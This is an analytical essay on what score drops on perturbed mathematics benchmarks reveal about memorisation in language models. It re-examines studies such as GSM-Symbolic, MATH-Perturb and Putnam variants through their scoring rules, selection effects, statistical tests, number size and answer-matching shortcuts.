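Each of these comparisons measures the difference between a model's scores on two sets of questions. If the second set is harder, the score will fall even for a model that has never seen the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated the difficulty of the Putnam problems of Hao and colleagues, and its ratings show how large this effect can be.

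On the 537 pairs that the judge model rated equally difficult, the average accuracy of the 18 models fell 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. Over all 1,051 pairs, the average fall calculated from each model's scores was 10.0 points. This implies a fall of about 17 points on the other 514 pairs, where the judge model had rated nearly all the new versions harder.

Part of this contrast arises because models scored lower on the originals in the 537 pairs, so their scores had less room to fall. Relative losses, which adjust for this, were 16% on the 537 pairs and 35% overall. Excluding the versions of unequal difficulty therefore removes more than half of the relative loss.

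The remaining 3.4 points are not all due to memorised answers either, since renaming alone lowered scores on the same problems by up to 2.0 points. Hao and colleagues also checked the 333 pairs in which the problem and its solution had both stayed about the same length. The average loss on these was 5.6 points with new numbers and at most 3.1 with new names. Both checks still show a real difference between the two kinds of change, but it is much smaller than in the headline figures.

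It is also unclear how many of the originals the models had seen. Hao and colleagues took most of their pre-2017 problems from scanned books and argue that the usual web collections did not include accurate digital copies. If they are right, memorised answers can explain only a small part of the drop in scores on their set. Gulati and colleagues, whose problems come from the same competition, state that the originals are freely available online, and they take the lower scores on their variants as a sign of memorisation.

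Accuracy alone also doesn't show how a model went wrong. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) records the type of failure as well as the score on school arithmetic. It applies seven kinds of change, at up to five strengths, to the 100 questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues used.

To find out why models failed on variants, Hao and colleagues took problems that a model had solved in the original but failed in a new version, and gave the model the start of an expert solution, up to the first equation. This often helped with renamed problems. Across four models, the model succeeded only with the expert's opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The opening made no significant difference on problems with new numbers.

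They interpret this as a failure to carry a plan over to a new setting. But the opening of an expert solution gives the model at least the beginning of the plan, so a model that still fails may be stuck on the calculation that follows, such as the cubic equation in the new version of the buoy problem.

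## What a drop in score measures

A model's score can drop even if it has memorised nothing. The cause may be harder variants, wrong answer keys, the scoring rule, the choice of questions, the size of the numbers or chance. The published results are detailed enough to estimate how much of a drop several of these causes explain.

### Four right answers instead of one

Because Srivastava and colleagues require four right answers for each question, occasional mistakes alone produce a gap, and a short calculation gives its size. Suppose that a model has the same chance, *p*, of solving any version of any question, and that one success does not make another more likely. It solves a share *p* of the originals and a share *p*⁴ of the sets of four, so its reasoning gap is

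(*p* − *p*⁴) ÷ *p* = 1 − *p*³

At *p* = 0.8 this gives 48.8%, the 49% mentioned earlier, and even at *p* = 0.95 the gap is 14.3%.

This is the largest gap that chance alone can produce at a given accuracy, because under the formula the model is equally likely to fail every question. A model that always solves the same four-fifths of the questions and never solves the rest also scores 80%, but its gap is zero. The gap therefore depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed across questions as well as on how many it makes.

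### Strict and loose scores

Yao and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways, which lets readers separate the effect of the scoring rule from the rest of a drop. Their loose score is the average accuracy over the variants, and their strict score is the share of problems for which the model solves every variant (up to five per problem). The smaller models answered each variant 16 times. The researchers repeatedly drew one answer per variant at random and averaged the scores over the draws.

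Light-R1-7B-DS, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 78.6% on the original AMC questions. On the variants, its strict score was 54.9% and its loose score was 75.8%. Of the 23.7 points lost under strict scoring, 20.9 came from the requirement to solve every variant and only 2.8 from lower average accuracy. The 2.8-point figure may be slightly too low, because the original can be one of the five variants. If it always is, the model lost 3.5 points on the other four.

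Light-R1's mistakes were spread unevenly across problems. If its chance of solving every variant had been 75.8%, it would have solved all five variants of a problem only 25% of the time, and its strict score would have been about 29% with the three fixed questions included. Its actual strict score was 54.9%, so it could solve many problems almost every time and rarely solved others.

The strongest models show the same contrast on the 2025 AIME:

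| Model | Originals | Variants, loose | Variants, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| SEED-THINK v1.6 | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

Under strict scoring these models lost between 16.7 and 22.9 points. Under loose scoring they all lost between 6 and 7.

Memorised answers could explain the smaller loss, but results from the other two contests give some reason to doubt this. The same four models lost 0.2 to 1.8 points on the 2023 AMC and 2.8 to 4.8 on the 2024 AIME, again under loose scoring. The AMC questions are older and had more time to enter training data, so exposure alone would have caused a larger loss on the AMC. But the models could solve nearly every AMC question without memorised answers, so memorisation would help them more on the harder AIME.

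The scoring rule also affects the paper's headline result. Its abstract reports that scores fell by an average of 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on the 2024 AIME and 72.9% on the 2025 AIME, and attributes these falls to models trained by reinforcement learning. These averages use the strict score and cover the six small models, one of which is a base model without that training. With the loose score, the same models lost an average of 15%, 16% and 14%. Under the strict score, the decline appears to grow from contest to contest because a model that seldom solves one variant hardly ever solves five.

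One of the six, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, does show a large loss under either rule. It fell from 36.9% on the AMC originals to 22.7% under loose scoring. It could also complete more than half of MATH-500 word for word, so memorised answers are a likelier explanation for its drop than for Light-R1's.

### The case for strict scoring

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main measure. They argue that a model that understands a problem should also solve it with other numbers, and that a model can too easily pass a single version by luck. Many contest answers are small whole numbers such as 0 or 1. A model with a 50% chance of guessing one such answer has about a 3% chance of guessing five in a row.

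Strict scoring can also separate models that have the same average. Suppose one model solves every variant of 80% of the problems and none of the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any variant of any problem. Both have a loose score of 80%, but with five variants per problem, the first has a strict score of 80% and the second about 33%. The first is the better choice for someone who repeats the same calculation every month with new figures.

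These are good reasons to publish a strict score, but not to subtract it from an ordinary score on the originals, because that compares success on all five attempts with success on one. A fairer baseline is the share of originals that the model solves five times out of five, which Yao and colleagues could have calculated for the smaller models from their repeated answers. Strict scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if they require the same number of right answers.

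### Questions chosen because a model solved them

A model answers some questions correctly that it would get wrong on another attempt. If researchers test variants of only the questions it solved, its score will therefore fall, whatever the variants contain. Similarly, athletes picked for one exceptional result do less well on average the next time.

The reasoning gap has this selection built in, because a model gets no credit for solving the variants of a question if it failed the original. Luck on the originals can therefore only raise the gap. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model always solves 550 of the 5,000 MATH questions and has a one-in-six chance on any version of the other 4,450.

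| Versions it must solve | Questions credited | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1,292 | – |
| Original and one snapshot | 674 | 47.8% |
| Original and two snapshots | 571 | 55.8% |
| Original and three snapshots | 553 | 57.2% |

This model has memorised nothing, yet it scores 25.8% on the originals and has a gap of 57.2%, close to GPT-4's published 25.98% and 58.35%. Most of the gap appears with the first snapshot, because the model rarely repeats a lucky success. A gap that hardly grows after the first snapshot is therefore poor evidence against lucky successes on the originals.

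There is no evidence that GPT-4 behaved like the invented model. Srivastava and colleagues describe GPT-4's gap with one snapshot as close to its final value, whereas the invented model's is almost ten points below its final value. One chance in six is also high for a pure guess, since MATH answers are not multiple-choice. It more plausibly reflects a partial skill, where the model can handle the numbers in one version of a question but not in most others.

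On the renamed Putnam problems of Hao and colleagues, models failed a median of 40% of the problems they had already solved, but their overall scores fell by about 3 points because they also solved some problems they had previously failed. A study that tested only the previously solved problems would have missed those gains.

Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided this bias by testing every template, regardless of which original questions a model had solved. When that is too expensive, evaluators can use one snapshot to choose the questions and a different snapshot to measure accuracy on the variants.

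### How much a hundred questions can show

Another weakness of the comparison by Mirzadeh and colleagues is that it rests on only 100 originals. They used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of a model's 50 snapshot scores differed from its score on the originals, and found a significant difference for nearly every model. This test treats the score on the originals as exact.

Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the snapshots, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With 50 snapshots, the test flags any difference of more than about one point. But the 88% is itself an estimate from only 100 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes 82.1%.

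*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, re-analyses the published totals with a test that allows for uncertainty in both the original and variant scores. Of the 25 models, only Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did significantly worse on the variants, and only Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are among those that look like copying errors in the original paper, which leaves significant differences only for Phi-2 and the Mistral model. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main focus.

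Models can do worse as a group even when no single model's drop is significant. The post therefore also compares originals and variants across two sets of seven models, chosen so that no model family counts twice. It finds weak evidence that scores fell overall, with two-sided p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. The same methods clearly confirm that irrelevant remarks lower scores, since every model did significantly worse on questions containing them.

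Chance also accounts for the spread in scores between snapshots that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%. If it had a 79.1% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 ÷ 100), or 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was only 3.0 points, again because a model tends to solve or fail the same templates each time. Chance also produces a wider spread as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the wider range of scores on questions with extra conditions is not evidence that models were matching patterns.

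### A comparison question by question

The blog post had only total scores, which can't be used to compare each variant with its original. That comparison removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the open models to get results for each question.

They used a mixed model, a statistical method that here gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates whether its variants are harder for the language model than the original. The result is an odds ratio. If the language model's odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 on the originals and 2 to 1 on the variants, the ratio is 0.5.

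Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, and none did significantly better. The first version of the paper reported ten significant drops. The current version replaces a standard approximation with bootstrapping, which refits the statistical model to about 2,000 resampled sets of results, and two of the ten drops are no longer significant. Testing 20 models also makes it more likely that some drops will appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

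That is much weaker evidence than the original paper implied, but it doesn't show that scores stayed the same. In these new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall was 5.3 points. The 20 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals and many belong to the same families. Still, the most natural reading is that scores fell modestly for most of these models, though 100 originals are too few to establish this for each model individually.

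The new runs also support the suspicion that the original paper contains copying errors. In the new runs, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points, compared with 24.4 in the original paper, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points, where the original paper reported a gain of 13.6.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. The blog post examines the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, which is about a child's toys. In the original question, there are 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings, and the solver must find the number of bouncy balls, which is 14. The template sets the total between 100 and 500 and the answer between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original question.

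To estimate the effect of these larger numbers, the post measures how two models' error rates in plain addition vary with the number of digits and carries. It then applies those rates to the three sums in the toy question. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost in the original paper. But for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points. The estimate also covers only one template, which may not be typical.

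Długosz and colleagues checked the full set and found that the whole numbers in the variants are systematically larger than those in the originals, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This means that, at the value where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers at or below that value is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

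To allow for this shift, Długosz and colleagues measured the total number of digits in each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The baker's question scores 2.6 with 14 trays, 6 rolls and 5 burnt, and 3.2 with 23, 8 and 9. Changing only the original 14 trays to 4,871 would raise the score from 2.6 to 5.2. Adding this measure to the mixed model shows how much of each drop remains for questions with numbers of similar size.

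| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
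| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight drops stay significant without the correction for multiple tests. The other four lost significance, but this doesn't mean the drops disappeared. Gemma 2B's odds ratio, for example, moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to cross the threshold. Number size explains a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini but very little for several other models.

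The measure also ignores fractions, decimals and the size of the intermediate results, so it can miss difficulties that arise during the calculation. A more direct test is to remove the arithmetic from the model's task. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each question, and a computer then ran it.

Phi-2's 20-point drop largely disappeared when it had to write a Python program to answer each question. Its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% with one prompt and 63.8% with another, while its score on the originals rose less, to 63.0% and 66.0%. If Phi-2 had done better on the originals because it had memorised their answers, the drop should have remained when it wrote programs. The drop was evidently caused by mistakes in arithmetic.

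The scores of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral fell significantly only when the prompt used the standard GSM8K worked examples, and with that prompt the size of the numbers made no significant difference to their scores. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for these two models' results except patterns learned from training data, but they acknowledge that general sensitivity to prompt format could look similar.

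### Wrong sums and wrong methods

Researchers can also sort a model's wrong answers by cause. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) did this automatically in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. They made templates from 250 GSM8K training questions and generated 2,000 variants of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999.

A second language model replaced the numbers in each solution with the template's variables. Suppose someone buys 4 pens at $3 each and the tested model writes 3 × 4 = 15. The second model turns this into price × number, which matches the template's formula, so the mistake counts as a calculation error. If the tested model had added 3 and 4, the formula would not match, and the mistake would count as a reasoning error.

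The table shows the average results for six open models, as shares of all their answers.

| | Originals | Numbers up to 99 | Numbers up to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 3.3% | 17.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning errors | 9.9% | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| Calculation errors as a share of all errors | 25.0% | 59.0% | 71.6% |

The total error rate was 18.8 points higher on the variants with smaller numbers than on the originals. Calculation errors account for 14.6 of those points, or more than three quarters. Even with the smaller numbers, the arithmetic was much harder than in the originals. In one original, 5 kg of apples at $2 per kg and 3 packs of sugar that are each $1 cheaper cost $13 in total. A variant could have 47 kg at $63 per kg and 82 packs that are each $18 cheaper, for a total of $6,651.

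Reasoning errors also increased, by 4.2 points, so arithmetic was not the only problem. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the second model failed to convert about one solution in ten, and a failed conversion could make an arithmetic slip look like a wrong method. The rest could reflect memorised solutions, which are more likely here than in most studies because the original questions come from a training set that developers are free to use. Large numbers could also make a model more likely to use the wrong method, since reasoning errors rose again when the numbers grew to four digits.

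### Easy and hard instances of the same template

Even a carefully written template produces questions of unequal difficulty. One GSM-Symbolic template is about a cook who peels and then sautés shrimps. If the cook peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 120 shrimps take 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 minutes. The template also allows a cook who peels 8 a minute and sautés 25 in 17 minutes, in which case 200 shrimps take 25 + 8 × 17 = 161 minutes. The steps are the same, but 8 × 17 is harder to work out than 4 × 10.

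Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) developed logic-preserving difficulty scaling (*LPDS*), a way to find the instances of a template on which a model is most likely to fail. The method collects the model's correct solutions to other instances of the template and measures how far its response to a new instance departs from them. One version of the measure counts how many words or parts of words would have to change to match a correct solution, and another compares the model's internal activations while it writes.

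The researchers generated 1,000 instances of each of 300 templates from school mathematics, finance and engineering. For Llama 3.1 8B on the school problems, the measure of difficulty based on activations rated an instance the model got wrong as harder than one it got right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random measure. Measures based only on the text of the question did little better than random, so reading an instance is not a reliable way to judge whether it will be hard for a particular model.

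A search changes one slot of the template at a time and keeps the values that raise the difficulty most. The drop in score from the original questions was up to five times as large on the instances it found as on random instances. The models tested were from the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

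A drop in score therefore depends on how the evaluator picks the instances, even if every instance follows the original question's logic. Mondorf and colleagues argue that random instances overstate how robust a model is. The worst cases are the ones that matter to someone who needs a model to work every time, but they are unsuitable for detecting memorisation, because the search selects instances that are difficult for the model and the originals are not selected that way. Responses with a moderate difficulty score mostly contained small arithmetic errors, which are unrelated to whether the model had seen the original.

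### Designing a sound comparison

To show the effect of having seen a question, a comparison must keep everything else equal between the original and its variants. That requires at least the following:

1. **Questions.** Include every question that has a real template, whether or not the model solved the original, and report fixed questions separately.
2. **Numbers.** Draw the values from a range around the original ones, leave out the original combination itself, and check the answers by a second method.
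3. **Scoring.** Use the average accuracy for the main comparison. If there is also a strict score, apply it to both sides with the same number of attempts.
4. **Arithmetic.** Repeat the test with Python available, to see whether the loss remains when the model no longer has to do the sums.
5. **Statistics.** Compare each original with its own variants, and base the uncertainty on the number of templates rather than the number of instances.

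None of the comparisons described so far meets all five conditions, and even one that did would leave a difference between the two sets. People who write questions choose numbers that work out neatly, and random numbers are often harder to calculate with, so a model might score higher on the original questions even if it had never seen them.

A control group can measure this remaining difference. The evaluators would commission new questions in the same style, keep them private, and write templates for them in the same way. The model cannot have memorised these originals, so the drop in its score on their variants measures the effect of changing the numbers alone. If a model's score fell by 9 points on the published questions and 6 on the private ones, the estimated effect of memorisation would be 3 points.

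Measuring an effect that small requires many questions. At 88% accuracy, the score on 100 original questions has a standard error of about 3 points, which is as large as the effect in this example. With 1,000 originals, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Generating more variants of the same 100 questions would not help much, because the score on the originals would be just as uncertain.

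## Solving a variant by matching it to the original

A model can sometimes answer a variant by recalling the original question and adjusting its answer, rather than solving the variant itself. Srivastava and colleagues concede that for some of their programs "a pattern match against the original static QA" (question and answer) would be enough. They add that such cases should be rare, but give no count.

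Their examples suggest that these cases are common. One MATH question they print asks for (−√5321)², which is 5,321. Whatever number replaces 5,321, the answer is that number. Another gives the equations *x*³ + 5*x*² + *px* + *q* = 0 and *x*³ + 7*x*² + *px* + *r* = 0, which have two roots in common, and asks for the third root of each. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2*x*² + *r* − *q* = 0, whose roots are the two shared ones. It has no *x* term, so they add up to zero. The first equation's three roots add up to −5, so its third root is −5. By the same argument, the second equation's third root is −7.

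Srivastava and colleagues expected that only top models that can manipulate symbols would solve new versions of this question, and they report that this happened. But someone who has seen the version with 5 and 7 and its answer, (−5, −7), could guess without any algebra that 4 and 9 give (−4, −9).

The main text of their paper includes ten MATH questions. For at least four of them, a reader could use the original numbers and answer to guess a rule that also solves new versions. These four are the two above, the quadratic whose lowest point is at half of 14, and the SIXTEEN question, which can be solved by counting the letters. The ten questions are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark. They also don't show that any model used such a rule. GPT-4 did solve every version of 15 questions that the researchers found highly surprising,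 and matching is one possible explanation.

### Four questions that a match can solve

A variant is easiest to solve by matching when only its names and wording have changed, because the original answer is still correct. Gulati and colleagues made 63 Putnam variations of this kind to stop models from recognising the problems, but rewording hardly affects strong models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tests models on 130 contest problems and 520 reworded versions. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the reworded versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.4%. A model would get such scores whether it solved each version afresh or recognised the problem and remembered its answer.

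The cylinder program by Khan and colleagues changes the answer but not the rule for finding it. In the original question, a cylinder with a volume of 10 cubic feet has its radius doubled and its height tripled. Volume grows with the square of the radius, so it becomes 2² × 3 = 12 times as large, or 120 cubic feet. The program draws a new volume, radius and height, but uses only the volume. The words "doubled" and "tripled" are fixed in the text, so the answer is always 12 times the new volume. A model can therefore pass every version by multiplying by 12, without working out that the change in radius must be squared. Turning the two factors into slots would fix this. If the radius triples and the height doubles, for example, the volume becomes 18 times as large.

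With the growing-spiral problem from the Putnam, a match saves much more work. The hard part is to find the points on which no spiral can end. For a grid that runs from 0 to *N* in both directions, the published solution lists these:

- every point with *x* = 0;
- the points with *y* = 0 or *y* = 1, from *x* = 1 onwards;
- the points with *y* = 2, from *x* = 2 onwards;
- the points with *y* = 3, from *x* = 3 onwards.

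The count is 5*N* − 2, and a model that has memorised this formula can answer every version. A model that has memorised the original solution's sum for *N* = 2011, which is 2012 + 2011 + 2011 + 2010 + 2009, can also do so by adding the change in *N* to each number.

Using a rectangular grid would help, but drawing *N* from a wider range would not. If *x* runs to 100 and *y* to 60, the count is 61 + 100 + 100 + 99 + 98 = 458. The formula gives 498 or 298, depending on which limit the model uses for *N*. A model that has memorised only the formula therefore cannot answer correctly, though one that has memorised the whole list of points still can.

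The question about when neighbouring values of Euler's *n*² − *n* + 41 first share a factor can be varied by replacing 41 with any odd number *c* above 1. The answer is then the smallest prime factor of *c*, so a model can copy it from the question when *c* is prime, but not when *c* is composite. For example, 77 gives 7. Whether copying works therefore depends on the range from which *c* is drawn.

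Of the 45 odd numbers from 11 to 99, 21 are prime. If a program drew from all 45 with equal probability, a model that always copied *c* would pass one version 47% of the time, but three versions in a row only about 10% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues found that no model could solve the new versions, and took this to mean that the models lacked the graduate-level reasoning the question needs. They keep their programs secret, so it is unclear whether the new versions included composite numbers. If they used only primes, the models could have answered correctly by copying *c*, which needs no mathematics, and failed to do so.

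### Choosing inputs that break the match

To prevent matching, the new numbers must change the relation between the question and its answer. This usually requires varying every quantity the answer depends on, including those written as words. Using a wide range of numbers is not enough, because the rules for the cylinder and the spiral work for numbers of any size.

An author can test a program for this weakness by running a few deliberately crude solvers on a hundred of its instances. One always returns the original answer, another copies a number from the question, and a third scales the original answer in proportion to the number that changed. The third would answer every version of the cylinder question correctly. A solver that copied *c* would also answer every version of the Euler's polynomial question correctly if the program drew only primes.

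Breaking the match can also make a question harder, which distorts the comparison. The smallest prime factor of 77 is easy to find by hand, but that of 7,387 (83 × 89) takes much longer, so the composite numbers should be small. Some questions have no better version. For example, changing anything but the number in (−√5321)² makes it a different exercise. Evaluators could report such questions separately, along with those that have no variants.

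### Changes that make the old method fail

Matching can also cause a model to answer wrongly when the new question looks like the original but needs a different solution. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible while making sure the answer changed.

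In the simple version, the original method still works. Most simple versions only change the numbers, though some ask for a related quantity or add a condition that doesn't affect the method. In the hard version, the original method fails and the solver needs more advanced mathematics. For example, the writers raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number so large that trying every case was no longer practical. They also relaxed conditions to cover more general cases, or removed a symmetry that had made the problem manageable.

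A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers re-examined every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. The models had to reason step by step without a code interpreter, because a short search program can solve many of the problems.

The edits left the problems easy to recognise. Huang and colleagues used a standard measure of text similarity to search all 279 original problems for the one each new version came from. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for the simple versions and 0.986 for the hard ones.

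| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
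| Average of all 18 models | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |

The abstract reports that scores fall from the simple versions to the hard ones by 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for the Gemini model. From the originals to the hard versions, the falls are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

### What the training problems add

Of the 279 originals, 164 come from the MATH training set, which developers are free to use, and 115 come from its test set. The test-set problems serve as a control group, which most studies of variants lack. With simple changes, the average score of the 18 models fell by 4.2 points on problems from the training set and by 0.1 on those from the test set. The simple changes seem to have made the problems no harder on average, and the most likely explanation for the 4-point difference is that the models had been trained on more of the training-set problems. The true effect of having trained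 on a problem could be larger, because some models had probably been trained on test-set problems too.

One model, MetaMath, accounts for much of this difference. Its developers trained it on reworked questions from the MATH training set. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems in their original form but 12 after simple changes. On the test problems, it solved 6 in their original form and 9 after simple changes. Without MetaMath, the models' scores fall by an average of 3.0 points on training problems and 0.3 on test problems.

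MetaMath hadn't simply stored the answers, however. It failed simple versions of at least 41 problems that it solved in their original form, but only 13 of all its wrong answers on simple versions matched the original answer. Across the 18 models, such matches made up 4.5% of the errors on simple versions and 6.5% of those on hard ones, and some must be coincidences. MetaMath had apparently learned something longer than an answer but too closely tied to the original numbers to work with others.

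Between the simple and the hard versions, the average score fell by similar amounts on training problems (16.8 points) and test problems (18.1 points). If models had lost these points mainly because they remembered particular problems, the drop should have been larger on the training problems. Greater difficulty explains the drop better, although a model could also have learned an unsuitable habit from many similar problems.

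### How the old method misled the models

Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard version but had solved the original or the simple version. There were 56 such problems out of 279 for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Even if they read 20 for each model, the true shares could be from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude, so the figures can't show that a stronger model is more prone to errors from memorisation.

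If the 40% figure is right, memorisation caused o1-mini to get about 22 problems wrong. That is 8% of the set, or about half of the model's 15.8-point fall. The same calculation for Claude gives 29 problems, or 10% of the set, compared with a fall of 25.8 points.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and three chosen at random give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit together with the second presenter in the middle, which is true in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude wrote down the new condition, reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right 10 times, and 3 of its 10 mistakes were of this kind.

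In the other, more puzzling example, the original asks for all whole numbers *n* that satisfy ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version changes the denominators from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 3, and asks for the *smallest* solution. Both 10 and 13 satisfy the new equation, so the right answer is 10. o1-mini gave both numbers in 5 of 20 attempts.

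Huang and colleagues think o1-mini did this because it remembered what the original asked for. But the model had done the new mathematics correctly, and a person who had never seen the original might also list every solution and forget to pick the smallest. To tell whether the cause was memory or carelessness, researchers would need to test the model on similar questions whose originals it cannot have seen.

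Newer models also do worse on harder rewrites. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites AMC and AIME problems to make them more difficult. Scores fell by a relative average of 21.7% across 23 models, and GPT-5's score was among those that fell. Harder problems would be expected to lower scores anyway, so the drop is weak evidence of false matches.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes changes that come closer to isolating the effect. People who know a problem well alter it to exploit its conventions or unstated assumptions, but keep the answer the same. On one problem, accuracy for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%. A model that repeated a stored answer would still have been right, so something in the new wording must have disrupted its reasoning. However, this is one problem, and the change was designed to cause failure.

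### Giving the model the original

Researchers can't directly see what a model has memorised, but they can put the original problem and its solution into the prompt and measure how the model's score changes. Huang and colleagues did this for all 18 models. On the simple versions, 17 models improved and o1-mini's score stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard versions, 12 models improved, three stayed the same and three did worse. Claude's score rose from 38.7% to 49.5%.

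Seeing the original as a worked example generally helped models more than seeing a random problem from the same subject. This was true for all 15 models compared on the simple versions and for 14 of them on the hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% on the simple versions without an example, 28.3% with a random one and 36.6% with the original.

A solved variant can also help a model answer the original question. When Khan and colleagues gave the same Llama model a solved variant before each of 307 hard MATH problems, its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 38.7%. On other variants from the same program, a solved variant raised its accuracy from 14.6% to 31.2%. The researchers did not test random examples, so part of the gain may come from having any example to follow.

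Huang and colleagues emphasise the harm the original can do. With it in the prompt, o1-mini solved 24 hard versions that it had failed without it, but failed 24 that it had solved. They attribute such losses to the misleading solution. But o1-mini made only one attempt under each condition, and the repeated attempts above show that it sometimes fails a problem it usually solves. Running the test twice without the original would show how many answers change by chance. The evidence so far suggests that the original helped most models a little, even when its method no longer worked.

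### Whether reusing a method is memorisation

Researchers disagree about whether a model that applies a remembered method to new numbers has passed or failed the test. Huang and colleagues describe a new form of memorisation, in which a model learns techniques and applies them blindly. They argue that a robust model should solve the simple versions and also notice when a change makes the old method useless.

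Hao and colleagues want to measure whether a solver can carry a plan over to a new setting. In their view, a robust solver should reuse a plan that still works rather than start again. They criticise the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* for changing both the method and the difficulty, so either could explain a lower score. The criticism is fair, since the annotators had instructions to make those problems require harder skills. It also partly applies to Hao and colleagues' own Putnam versions with new numbers, many of which are harder than the originals.

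Srivastava and colleagues' standard for "true reasoning" is less strict than the phrase suggests. They write that GPT-4 might well work through the SIXTEEN question step by step if it had seen the logic before, but that it would be surprising for the model to invent the argument itself. A model that has learned the method from a published solution can therefore get a perfect result on their benchmark.

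The two sides have also observed opposite mistakes. Hao and colleagues found that when models failed the Putnam versions with new numbers, the models' solutions had drifted from the expert's plan, although that plan still worked. The models in *MATH-Perturb* sometimes kept to a plan that no longer worked. A model that reuses its methods more often would make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, so reducing memorisation is not a clear goal for developers.

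Stating what the score is for resolves much of the disagreement. If the goal is to find out whether a model can do compound-interest calculations, it doesn't matter where the model learned the method. It matters more if the goal is to use MATH to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar contest problems, because a model that learned its methods from solutions to the MATH questions will score too high, and changing the numbers won't reveal this. The only failure on both views is applying a method where it doesn't work.

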